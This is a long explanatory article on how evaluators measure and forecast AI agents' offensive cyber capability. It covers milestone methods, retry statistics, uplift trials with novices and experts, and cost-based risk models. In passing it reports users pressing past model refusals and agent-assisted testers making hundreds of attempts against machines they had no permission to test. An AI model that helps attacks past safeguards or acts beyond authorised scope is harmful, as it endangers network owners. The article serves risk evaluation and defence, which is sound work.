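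Runs that look different can still fail for the same reason. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that many faulty programs failed different tests but contained the same underlying mistake. The mistakes also tended to be ones that particular models made repeatedly.

McFadyen and colleagues saw a related pattern within single runs. On three of their benchmarks, at least 92% of failed runs ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer, rather than because it ran out of tokens.

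*UpSkill* (2026) suggests thinking about an "effective number of attempts" that is smaller than the actual number. In survey research, the standard correction for similar samples is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is here the number of attempts and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, ten attempts are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only five. This is a rough guide, because the formula was designed for averages, not the chance of at least one success.

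Pass@k remains correct for a task on which evaluators have measured the success rate, even if the model's attempts share a blind spot. If the model lacks an idea that the task requires, its success rate on that task is close to zero. Evaluators make a mistake when they take a success rate measured on other tasks and assume that enough retries will solve this one too.

Several short attempts may also be worse than one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten shorter runs sharing the same total token budget. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, splitting the budget raised the average chance of success from 66% to 72%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the average rose from 63% to 65%, but three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs. The benefit of splitting was generally smaller for newer models. The comparison didn't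 include cyber ranges, where an agent may need most of its budget to reach the difficult steps.

An attacker can get around some of an agent's blind spots by switching to a different model, changing the instructions or adding a hint from a human expert. Ten runs of the same setup don't measure the effect of these changes, so a pass@10 of zero is much better evidence about the agent tested than about what an attacker could do in ten attempts.

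## Can success at each stage be multiplied into a chance of overall success?

An agent may regularly pass some parts of a task that it has never completed in testing. Evaluators can use its success rate on each part to estimate how often it would complete the whole task.

The calculation relies on a basic rule of probability. If a task has *k* milestones and the agent has to pass them in order, then

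P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that an agent passes the second milestone once it has passed the first.

Each network in *RangeFactory* has three vulnerable machines that the attacker must capture in order. When the researchers told Kimi K3 which known flaws the machines had, it captured the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. It therefore captured the second machine in 87.0% of the runs where it captured the first (64.2 / 73.8), and the third in 86.8% of the runs where it captured the second. Multiplying 73.8%, 87.0% and 86.8% gives 55.7%, the completion rate.

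The product of the stage rates has to match the completion rate because both come from the same runs. The stage rates show where runs fail, but they add no information about overall success. Multiplying them is only useful for estimating overall success when evaluators measure each rate in a separate test, and in that case the estimate can be wrong.

### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024 for tasks that agents almost never complete. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests the method. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, run it several times from there, and multiply the success rates to estimate its chance of completing the whole task. They can create each starting point by writing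 a correct ("golden") solution to the earlier parts or by copying one of the agent's own successful runs up to that point.

Suppose a task has three milestones and an agent passes each one in 10% of attempts. Its true chance of completing the task is 0.1%, so 100 full runs would probably all fail. About 90 of them would end at the first milestone, and on average only one would attempt the third. With the milestone method, evaluators would see 100 attempts at each milestone.

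This makes the estimate much less noisy. If *p* is the true chance of overall success and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the rates for each milestone, the variance of the estimate from *N* full runs is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

and the variance with *N* attempts at each milestone is approximately

*p*² × [(1/*p*₁ − 1) + … + (1/*p*ₖ − 1)] / *N*

In the example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.32 percentage points for 100 full runs and about 0.05 for the milestone method. Part of the improvement comes from extra work, since the milestone method uses 300 milestone attempts and the 100 full runs use about 111. But 270 full runs, which would take the same effort as the milestone method, would still have a standard deviation of 0.19 points, more than three times the milestone method's.

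Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone method never has the higher variance if its assumptions hold. They do this by showing that the terms in square brackets add up to at most 1/*p* − 1. In the example, they add up to 27, while 1/*p* − 1 is 999.

Engineers have long used the same idea to estimate the chance of rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version called adaptive multilevel splitting. The algorithm scores many random samples, discards the low-scoring ones, makes varied copies of the rest, and repeats this until some samples reach the rare event. It doesn't need a golden solution, and because the intermediate levels are scores, they don't have to follow one planned route.

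### How the estimates compared with real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that involved running code, using a command line and solving logic or maths problems. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should suit the method. GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from copies of the model's own successful runs.

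The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Under ordered grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct result for every milestone in the right order. Under final-answer grading, only the last result counted. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Success, ordered grading | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Success, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 39% (48%) | 79% |
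| Freon volume | 58% | 56% (65%) | 91% |
| Food sales | 73% | 77% (84%) | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 25% (33%) | 29% |
| Agent script | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 3% |

With ordered grading, the measured success rate was inside the estimate's confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it was outside the interval on seven, and the estimate was too low every time. Two of those misses were by less than two percentage points, too small to mean much when the success rate comes from only 100 runs. The largest errors, on the scavenger hunt and freon tasks, were 35 to 40 points.

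This happens because, as with capture-the-flag milestones, agents can succeed in ways the list of milestones doesn't cover. In the scavenger hunt, the agent goes through a series of folders and solves a puzzle to find each new file. In 33 of the 100 runs, it submitted the correct final answer without submitting every earlier answer correctly and in order. In some of those runs the agent may have skipped a puzzle, and in others it may have solved the puzzle but failed to report the result. The milestone method counts none of these runs as successes, even though an attacker would only care about the last file.

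More testing doesn't fix this, because it only narrows the interval around a number that is too low. Underestimating is also more dangerous than overestimating, because it makes an agent look safer than it is. Højmark and colleagues expect larger errors on complex real-world tasks, which usually have more possible routes. A network with several ways in is one example.

The models in this experiment are old and the tasks are easy, so the errors may differ in size for current agents, but the cause of the errors doesn't depend on the model.

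### Expert best-of-N

If an agent fails every attempt at a milestone, multiplying the observed rates gives zero, whether the agent needed a small hint or was completely lost. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N, in which a person helps the agent, and evaluators estimate its unaided success rate from how much help it needed.

At each step, the model generates *N* possible next actions, and software sorts them from most to least likely according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If that is action number *i*, the help costs

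log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits

The top-ranked action therefore adds 1 bit, the second 2.6 bits and the fifth 4.9 bits. Each bit halves the estimated chance of success, so the estimate for a whole task is the product of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) over all its steps, where *i* is the action's rank at each step.

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they can serve as a guess about how far down the list the expert will have to go. But they aren't based on how often the agent takes a useful action on its own. If an agent never fails and the expert picks its top action at each of ten steps, the estimated chance of success is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, even though the true chance is 1.

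The same thing happened in the tests by Højmark and colleagues. In their simplest task, the agent submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of runs, but expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4%, about what eight top choices would produce. On the agent script task, which GPT-3.5 solved in 3% of runs, the estimate was 0.8%, so the method ranked the two tasks in the wrong order.

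No formula for converting bits into probabilities can fully solve this problem. Evaluators could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until it required as many bits as a hard one. The agent would still succeed far more often on the easy task, but any formula would give both tasks the same probability.

The researchers also tried having the expert count how many of the sampled actions at each stage would make progress, then multiplying the resulting shares. This gave an estimate of 98% for the doubling task, close to the real success rate, but only 24% for the freon task, which GPT-4o solved in 91% of runs.

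In expert best-of-N, a person steers the agent throughout a single run, whereas in ordinary best-of-*n* the agent gets no help. A success under expert best-of-N is therefore not evidence that the agent could complete the task alone, even with many attempts.

### What a failure costs the attacker

Pass@k measures success over repeated attempts that each start from scratch, but an attacker who fails at the last milestone may not have to start over.

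Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate the risk from a "campaign" of *B* attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. They compare two extremes. Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so a failure uses up only that attempt.

If the task has *k* milestones and each has the same small success probability *p*, the chance of completing it is about

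- *Bp*^*k* under full reset
- (*Bp*)^*k* / *k*! under full retention

Under full reset, the agent needs *k* successes in a row. The probability that a given sequence of *k* attempts all succeed is *p*^*k*, and there are roughly *B* places where such a sequence could end. Under full retention, the *k* successes can come at any point, so there are about *B*^*k*/*k*! ways to choose which attempts succeed, which is much larger than *B* when *B* is large.

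The formula for full retention is accurate only when *Bp* is well below 1, so the table below uses more exact calculations. It shows the risk for a task with four milestones and a 5% success rate at each.

| Attempts | Risk under full reset | Risk under full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | almost 100% |

The agent is equally capable in both columns. Many real targets are somewhere in between, because the attacker keeps some progress and loses the rest. For example, if the agent can save its progress only after the second milestone, the risk over 100 attempts is at most 3%.

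The right rule depends on the target. Attackers who work on their own copy of a program are close to full retention if they save the copy after each success. This is one of the cases in which Wei and colleagues allow retries. A live network whose defenders shut intruders out is closer to full reset. In a cyber range without defenders, an agent whose exploit fails can usually try another from a machine it already controls, so full retention is the better model.

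### How much can a record of failures rule out?

The "Implement paper" task in DeepMind's 2024 tests had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of success in one full run was probably below 1 in 2,700, but made no claim about repeated attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before the risk of completing the task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

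Estimating the chance of overall success first requires knowing how high the success rate at each milestone could be. If every milestone had a success rate of *p*, the chance of 40 failures in 40 attempts would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones would then be 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Unequal success rates that make the 40 failures equally likely give a lower chance of passing all four.

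The result depends on treating the four milestones together. Ten failures at one milestone are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, and multiplying four such rates gives about 0.9% (0.31⁴), roughly 150 times this calculation's result. But if all four rates were that high, 40 failures out of 40 would be extremely unlikely.

Under full reset, a run of four successes could end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, which gives *B* − 3 possibilities. Multiplying *B* − 3 by the 0.006% chance shows that the risk stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises that limit to 185. Under full retention, the limit is only 10 attempts, no more than the evaluators made at a single milestone.

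Extra testing also helps much less under full retention:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

If evaluators record 20 failures per milestone instead of 10, they can cover about 14 times as many attempts under full reset, but slightly less than twice as many under full retention. To show that the risk stays below 0.01% over a million attempts, they would need about 1,200 failures in total under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. No evaluator could run 16 million tests of a long task. If an attacker can save progress and retry easily, evaluators need some other argument that the risk is low.

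Where an agent can save its progress also affects which milestones need the most testing. Suppose each of four milestones has a 1% success rate and the agent can save its progress only after the third. Passing the first three would take about a million attempts on average, while the fourth would take about 100. An agent with 10,000 attempts would rarely reach the fourth milestone, but would probably pass it if it got there with enough attempts left. Evaluators should therefore divide nearly all their tests equally among the first three.

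### When prepared states are misleading

The limits of 169 and 10 attempts apply only if the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in a real attack than in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests don't check it. Their model also assumes there are no alternative routes or skipped milestones, which were the main cause of the errors that Højmark and colleagues found.

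In some tasks, the prepared states exactly match those the model would reach in a full run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how to estimate a model's success rate on single moves in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The fixed strategy determines every position in advance, so researchers can test a random sample of moves from the positions the model will face if it makes no mistakes. Evaluators cannot list in advance the positions a model will face when attacking a company network.

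A prepared state may contain fewer errors than one the agent would reach by itself. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half its runs were free of errors after 15 turns. The researchers then edited the conversation history to control how many earlier answers were wrong. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100.

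A golden solution gives the model an error-free history, so it could make a model that is affected by earlier errors look more reliable than it is. The problem may be smaller for current agents, because versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering weren't affected by earlier errors. But the task was only simple addition, and real attacks leave other problems, such as broken files and half-finished changes.

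Copying the agent's own runs can instead make the estimate too low. On the agent script task, GPT-3.5 passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 attempts, and those seven solutions were poor. Starting from them gave an overall estimate of 0.1%, compared with a measured rate of 1% under ordered grading. Starting from a human-written solution raised the estimate about 40-fold, to 4.3%.

Skills that work separately can also fail in combination. *RangeFactory* combined 239 vulnerabilities, each of which AI agents had already exploited separately, into 1,840 candidate networks. Even with instructions for every exploit, an agent completed only 62% of these networks. An exploit may fail in a new position because the network blocks a connection back to the attacker or the captured machine lacks a necessary tool. Testing from a prepared state without these obstacles gives a success rate that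 is too high.

Multiplying can also underestimate the risk when several milestones depend on the same hidden factor. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones if the target runs a certain old program, and fails both otherwise. If 10% of targets run the program and evaluators test each milestone separately on randomly chosen targets, they will measure a 10% success rate for both and calculate a 1% chance of overall success. The real chance is 10%, because the agent passes both milestones on every target that runs the program.

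The *RangeFactory* results suggest that something like this happens in practice, though less strongly. GPT-5.6 Luna captured the first machine in 44.3% of runs. If the other two machines had been equally hard and independent of the first, it would have captured all three in about 9% of runs, but it did so in 23.5%. Luna tended to stop early on difficult attacks, so it was probably more likely to keep going in the runs where it captured the first machine. The later machines could also have been easier, although the agent had to reach them through the ones it had already captured.

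Success rates measured on one model may not apply to its successor either. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, designed a task in which an agent has to find a value on a small network, complete eight other actions and then use the value to gain access. Among runs that found the value, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 205 of 210, while the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 90 of 249.

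Shao and colleagues also tested a hint that told the agent which services used the web protocol HTTP and which used SSH, a protocol for remote login. The control was a message of the same length that contained no useful information. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 66% of runs with the control message and 95% with the hint, but for Gemini 3.7 Flash the hint lowered the share from 99% to 79%. Help that evaluators include in a prepared state can therefore raise one model's measured success and lower another's.

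Suppose evaluators had measured how often Gemini 3.7 Flash found the value without the hint, but reused the older model's success rate for the rest of the task. They would have predicted that the newer model would succeed in about 97% of runs. It actually succeeded in 44%.

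## What does uplift at a single stage add to the risk?

Multiplying stage success rates also shows how much help at one stage raises the overall chance of success. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 90% chance of finding a suitable target, a 5% chance of then breaking in, and an 80% chance of stealing the data once inside. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 3.6%. The table shows how that chance changes if an AI system improves just one stage.

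| Improvement | Average of the three stage rates | Chance of overall success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 3.6% |
| Finding a target: 90% to 100% | 61.7% | 4.0% |
| Stealing the data: 80% to 100% | 65.0% | 4.5% |
| Breaking in: 5% to 10% | 60.0% | 7.2% |

Help with breaking in raises the chance of overall success by far the most, even though it raises the average the least. Raising a stage's success rate from *p* to *q* multiplies the chance of overall success by *q*/*p*, so a small gain at a hard stage can matter more than a large gain at an easy one. The attacker already finds targets 90% of the time, so perfect help with that stage can only multiply the overall chance by 1.11. Breaking in is the bottleneck, and perfect help with it would multiply the overall chance by 20.

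This calculation has the same weaknesses as the milestone method. For example, an AI system might break in more often but set off alarms, which would make the data harder to steal.

A hard stage also isn't a bottleneck if the attacker has an easier way past it. Anterola and colleagues treat initial access as something an attacker can achieve by phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password) or by exploiting a software flaw, so the chance of getting in is

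1 − (1 − *p*_phish)(1 − *p*_flaw)

If phishing works 30% of the time and exploiting a flaw independently works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 33.5% of the time. If a model's help doubles the exploit rate to 10%, that rises only to 37%. An evaluator who tested only exploits would see the success rate double, although the attacker would get in only about a tenth more often.

### Who gets the help?

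Suppose the attacker in the table gets an AI system that succeeds at each of the three stages 30% of the time. Working alone, the system completes the attack in 2.7% of attempts (0.3³), compared with 3.6% for the attacker alone. But if the attacker uses the system only to break in, the attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 21.6% of attempts, six times as often as before. A system that rarely completes the attack alone can therefore still give a person a large uplift.

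An expert might have success rates of 95%, 60% and 90% at the same stages, and so succeed in 51% of attempts overall. If each stage allows only one try, this system can't improve the expert's chances, because the expert is better at every stage. The expert may still save time by giving it routine work, such as writing scripts. So a test that measures only success could show a large uplift for novices and none for experts, even if the experts finish in half the time.

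### Where attackers spend their money

Google DeepMind's approach starts from cost. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is AI making cheap what used to be expensive, because high costs have kept complex attacks out of reach for most criminals. Their framework has four parts:

1. Collect a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and chose seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws.
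2. Divide each attack into phases and find the ones that cost attackers the most.
3. Test the AI system on the skills those phases require.
4. Estimate how much the system would reduce the cost of each attack.

Ten offensive security experts at Google studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. They estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need for each phase of an attack without AI, and how much other spending the phase would require. The researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

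| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malware or exploit) | 9 | 36% | $207,000 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $45,000 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,000 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $16,000 |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 3 | 6% | $17,000 |
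| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,000 |

By these shares, halving the cost of weaponization would make a typical attack about 18% cheaper, while making installation free would save only 3%. The $525,000 average for actions on objectives comes almost entirely from one attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and falls to $16,500 without it.

These costs are for a skilled professional. A novice may be unable to build an exploit however much they spend, so building one could account for a third of an expert's budget and yet be the novice's only real obstacle. The experts also studied successful attacks, which may make some phases look easier than they usually are.

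Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, in an experimental version, 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, with 30 commands for each. It solved 11. Six of those were among the ten easiest challenges, and five were among the other 40, which the researchers rated medium or hard. The success rates differed widely between skills:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% |
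| Malware development | 30% |
| Reconnaissance | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The model's best result, on staying hidden, matters less than it seems to when stages are weighted by cost. The researchers link staying hidden mainly to installation and to command and control, which together make up about 10% of the cost of an attack. The model's 30% on malware development is probably more important, because that work is part of weaponization, the most expensive phase. But staying hidden also protects the attacker's earlier work, a benefit that the cost of those two phases doesn't reflect.

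The rates are rough. The unrounded rate for exploiting vulnerabilities, 6.25%, is what one success in 16 would give, and some skills may have had easier challenges than others. The work a model saves an attacker also depends on how hard its failures are to spot. If a model writes working malware 30% of the time and failures are obvious, the attacker can discard them and save a lot of work, but if an expert has to spend a day checking each attempt, the model may save none.

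Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That was reasonable for a small model in early 2025, but the scores are now far out of date. The cost estimates should stay accurate longer, because they describe attacks without AI.

### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Cheaper attacks can increase harm even if each one is no more likely to succeed, because attackers can afford more of them. Quantitative risk models include this effect by estimating

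expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make five attempts a year, 3.6% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. That gives 18 successes and $3.6 million of harm a year. Doubling the break-in rate from 5% to 10% doubles the harm to $7.2 million, and so does doubling each attacker's attempts to ten a year. If AI does both, the harm quadruples to $14.4 million.

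Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of this kind for nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They first used incident data and expert review to estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, and then estimated how AI would change it. Some later work, including *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), credits these models to Barrett and colleagues.

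For the chance of success, they divided each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They multiplied terms of the form

P(*s*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, *B*)

where *s*ᵢ means that the attacker succeeds at tactic *i*, and *B* is the hardest benchmark task that the AI system can solve. The benchmarks were Cybench's competition puzzles and BountyBench's real vulnerabilities. No data show how often criminals succeed at a tactic with an AI system that can solve a given puzzle, so experts had to estimate it.

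Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, and estimated each of its ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 sets of estimates. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates.

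The researchers didn't ask about stages that already had a success rate of at least 85%, to keep the work manageable. The bottleneck calculation supports this choice, since perfecting such a stage would raise the overall chance of success by at most 18% in relative terms.

A computer simulation combined the experts' answers. Each run picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from the ranges that expert had given, and multiplied the values together. Many runs produced a range of possible annual losses. Because each run used only one expert's answers, an expert's pessimism about every factor carried through to the result. This gives a wider range than mixing the experts' answers, and better reflects their disagreement.

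The process took too long to repeat for every scenario, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates for the other eight, playing five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower, so such differences can change the total by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Better tests of individual stages therefore won't remove most of the uncertainty about harm.

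The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated harm fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. This decrease is hard to believe, since attackers can ignore tools that don't help them. Murray and colleagues think it came partly from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original estimates had, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

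The benchmarks are another weak point. The largest increase was in the phishing scenario, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, so that result depends mainly on the simulated experts' general knowledge. Models have since solved all of Cybench, so any factor based on it can't reflect further progress.

Still, the models show which assumption drives a result. An expert who thinks that AI will mostly increase the number of attacks can change that factor without changing the stage probabilities. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure to propose a common cyber threshold for AI companies, although they too leave out correlations between stages.

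### Trials with people

The most direct way to replace these estimates with measurements is to give some people AI and compare them with others who don't have it. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It randomly divided 157 people, some novices and some with more technical experience, into two roughly equal groups, one with AI tools and one without. Both groups attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. The AI group used models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

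On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast.

Most of the differences in completion weren't statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed, but there could still have been some uplift. If 40 novices had AI and 40 didn't, an 18-point gap around a 50% completion rate would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The comparison of speeds also leaves out everyone who failed, so if AI helped slower people finish, the average gain in speed would look smaller.

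AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people basic skills or the motivation to continue. As in the bottleneck example, help at the start adds little to the risk if nearly everyone still fails later. It could add much more once a better model can handle the later stages, because more people would reach them. The researchers recommend that future tests focus on bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

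Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured uplift from the products as released, which could be smaller than uplift from the same models without safeguards.

RAND soon found that the results were out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reran the challenges with Claude Code, a coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. People in the earlier trial had eight hours and a chatbot, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

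No novices took part in the rerun. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, left out any meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Because the human operator had almost nothing to do, this is good evidence that a novice who could install Claude Code would have succeeded on these challenges. The rerun had no comparison group, though, so it doesn't measure uplift. It also both used newer models and replaced a chatbot with an agent, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

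One model in the rerun used progress that another model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could do the same on a system that its owner had only partly repaired. Because of this head start, the model's time and cost underestimate what an attack from scratch would require.

A trial's finding of no uplift can be out of date by the time it is published, even if it was correct for the models tested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the transcripts of a 2025 trial in which AI did little to help novices with biology lab work. The models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

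Whether novices or experts gain more from AI is still unclear. NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest, had 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The two articles may rely on different measures. Teams also chose whether to use AI, and keener or better-prepared teams may have been more likely to do so. The contest is therefore weaker evidence than RAND's randomised trial.

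### Who joins the stages together?

An AI system can do well at each stage of an attack separately and still fail to carry out a whole one. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes testing the model on two sets of challenges based on the framework by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single bottleneck skill, but none of the 13 that simulated a whole attack. The scoring was generous, because Google gave the model between ten and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one succeeded.

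Google also designed the new challenges to be harder and more realistic, so failure to join the stages may not fully explain the result. Still, anyone who had seen only the score of 11 out of 12 would have badly overestimated what the model could do alone.

An attacker doesn't need the model to work alone, though. If the model can do each part, a person can carry the results from one stage to the next, decide what to try and notice when the model is stuck. The best evidence for this comes from *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated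 network. They also ran the agent by itself with the same testing budget.

| | Average score | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 27 | 3 of 20 |
| People with the agent | 66 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone (one run) | 76 | no |

The score gives points for each weakness found, and more for serious ones. On this score, the agent working alone did better than the average person using it. But it found weaknesses only in the outer part of the network, which everyone in the study broke into. The bottleneck was getting further in, which people with the agent did more than four times as often as people without it.

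According to the session records, the people intervened 1,131 times, and in nearly half of those interventions they told the agent what to do next. The largest share of interventions, 31%, came after an initial break-in, while they were trying to extend the attack.

The comparison between people with and without the agent is fairly strong, since a gap of 13 to three would rarely arise by chance. The comparison with the agent alone is much weaker, because a single run would fail 35% of the time even if the agent's true chance of reaching the internal network were 65%, the same as the assisted group's. The participants were also experienced, and a novice might not know where to steer the agent.

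Human involvement can even reduce performance. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that in a live capture-the-flag contest, poor prompts and missing context from the human players often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. Autonomous agents came second overall. However, capture-the-flag tasks are self-contained, so a person has less to piece together than in an attack on a network.

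The best models of late 2026 need much less help joining stages. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy range on their own. For networks like that one, a person who can only pass results between stages adds almost nothing.

That moves the bottleneck to whatever these models still do badly. For GPT-6 Astra, that is evading detection, which it managed in only 52% of attempts in Irregular's tests, compared with 100% for short network attacks and exploits. If those rates applied to one attack on a well-monitored network, better exploits would add nothing to its chance of success, while perfect evasion would nearly double it. A person who knows how to stay hidden could therefore help the model more than the model helps them at the other stages. Yu and colleagues' study suggests that ordinary users might instead make detection more likely. People with the agent made 505 attempts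 against machines they didn't have permission to test, compared with eight by people without it. On a network with active defenders, that kind of activity could expose the whole attack.

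## How does the choice of score change forecasts?

An agent's completion rate can stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise quickly, even if each model is only a little more reliable than the last. A forecaster who tracks only completions would therefore miss the early progress. Tracking the average number of steps completed would show a steadier rise, but the forecaster would still need a way to estimate when completions will start.

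### Steady progress can look like a jump

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose a range has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does. An agent passes each step with the same probability *p*, and a run ends at its first failure. The agent has to pass every step to finish, so

completion rate = *p*³²

The chance of completing at least *i* steps is *pⁱ*. Adding these chances for all 32 steps gives

average steps completed = *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*)

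| Chance of passing each step | Average steps | Completion rate | Chance of at least one completion in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 30% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% | 99% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | almost 100% |

On a 32-step task, raising an agent's success rate per step from 80% to 90% more than doubles the average number of steps it completes. It adds only three percentage points to the completion rate, because an agent that fails one step in ten will almost certainly fail somewhere in 32 steps. Raising the rate per step from 90% to 97% adds 34 points.

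The early progress also appears in the completion rate, which rises more than 40-fold, from 0.08% to 3.4%. But at the lower rate, evaluators would need over 1,200 runs to expect one success, and they usually have about ten.

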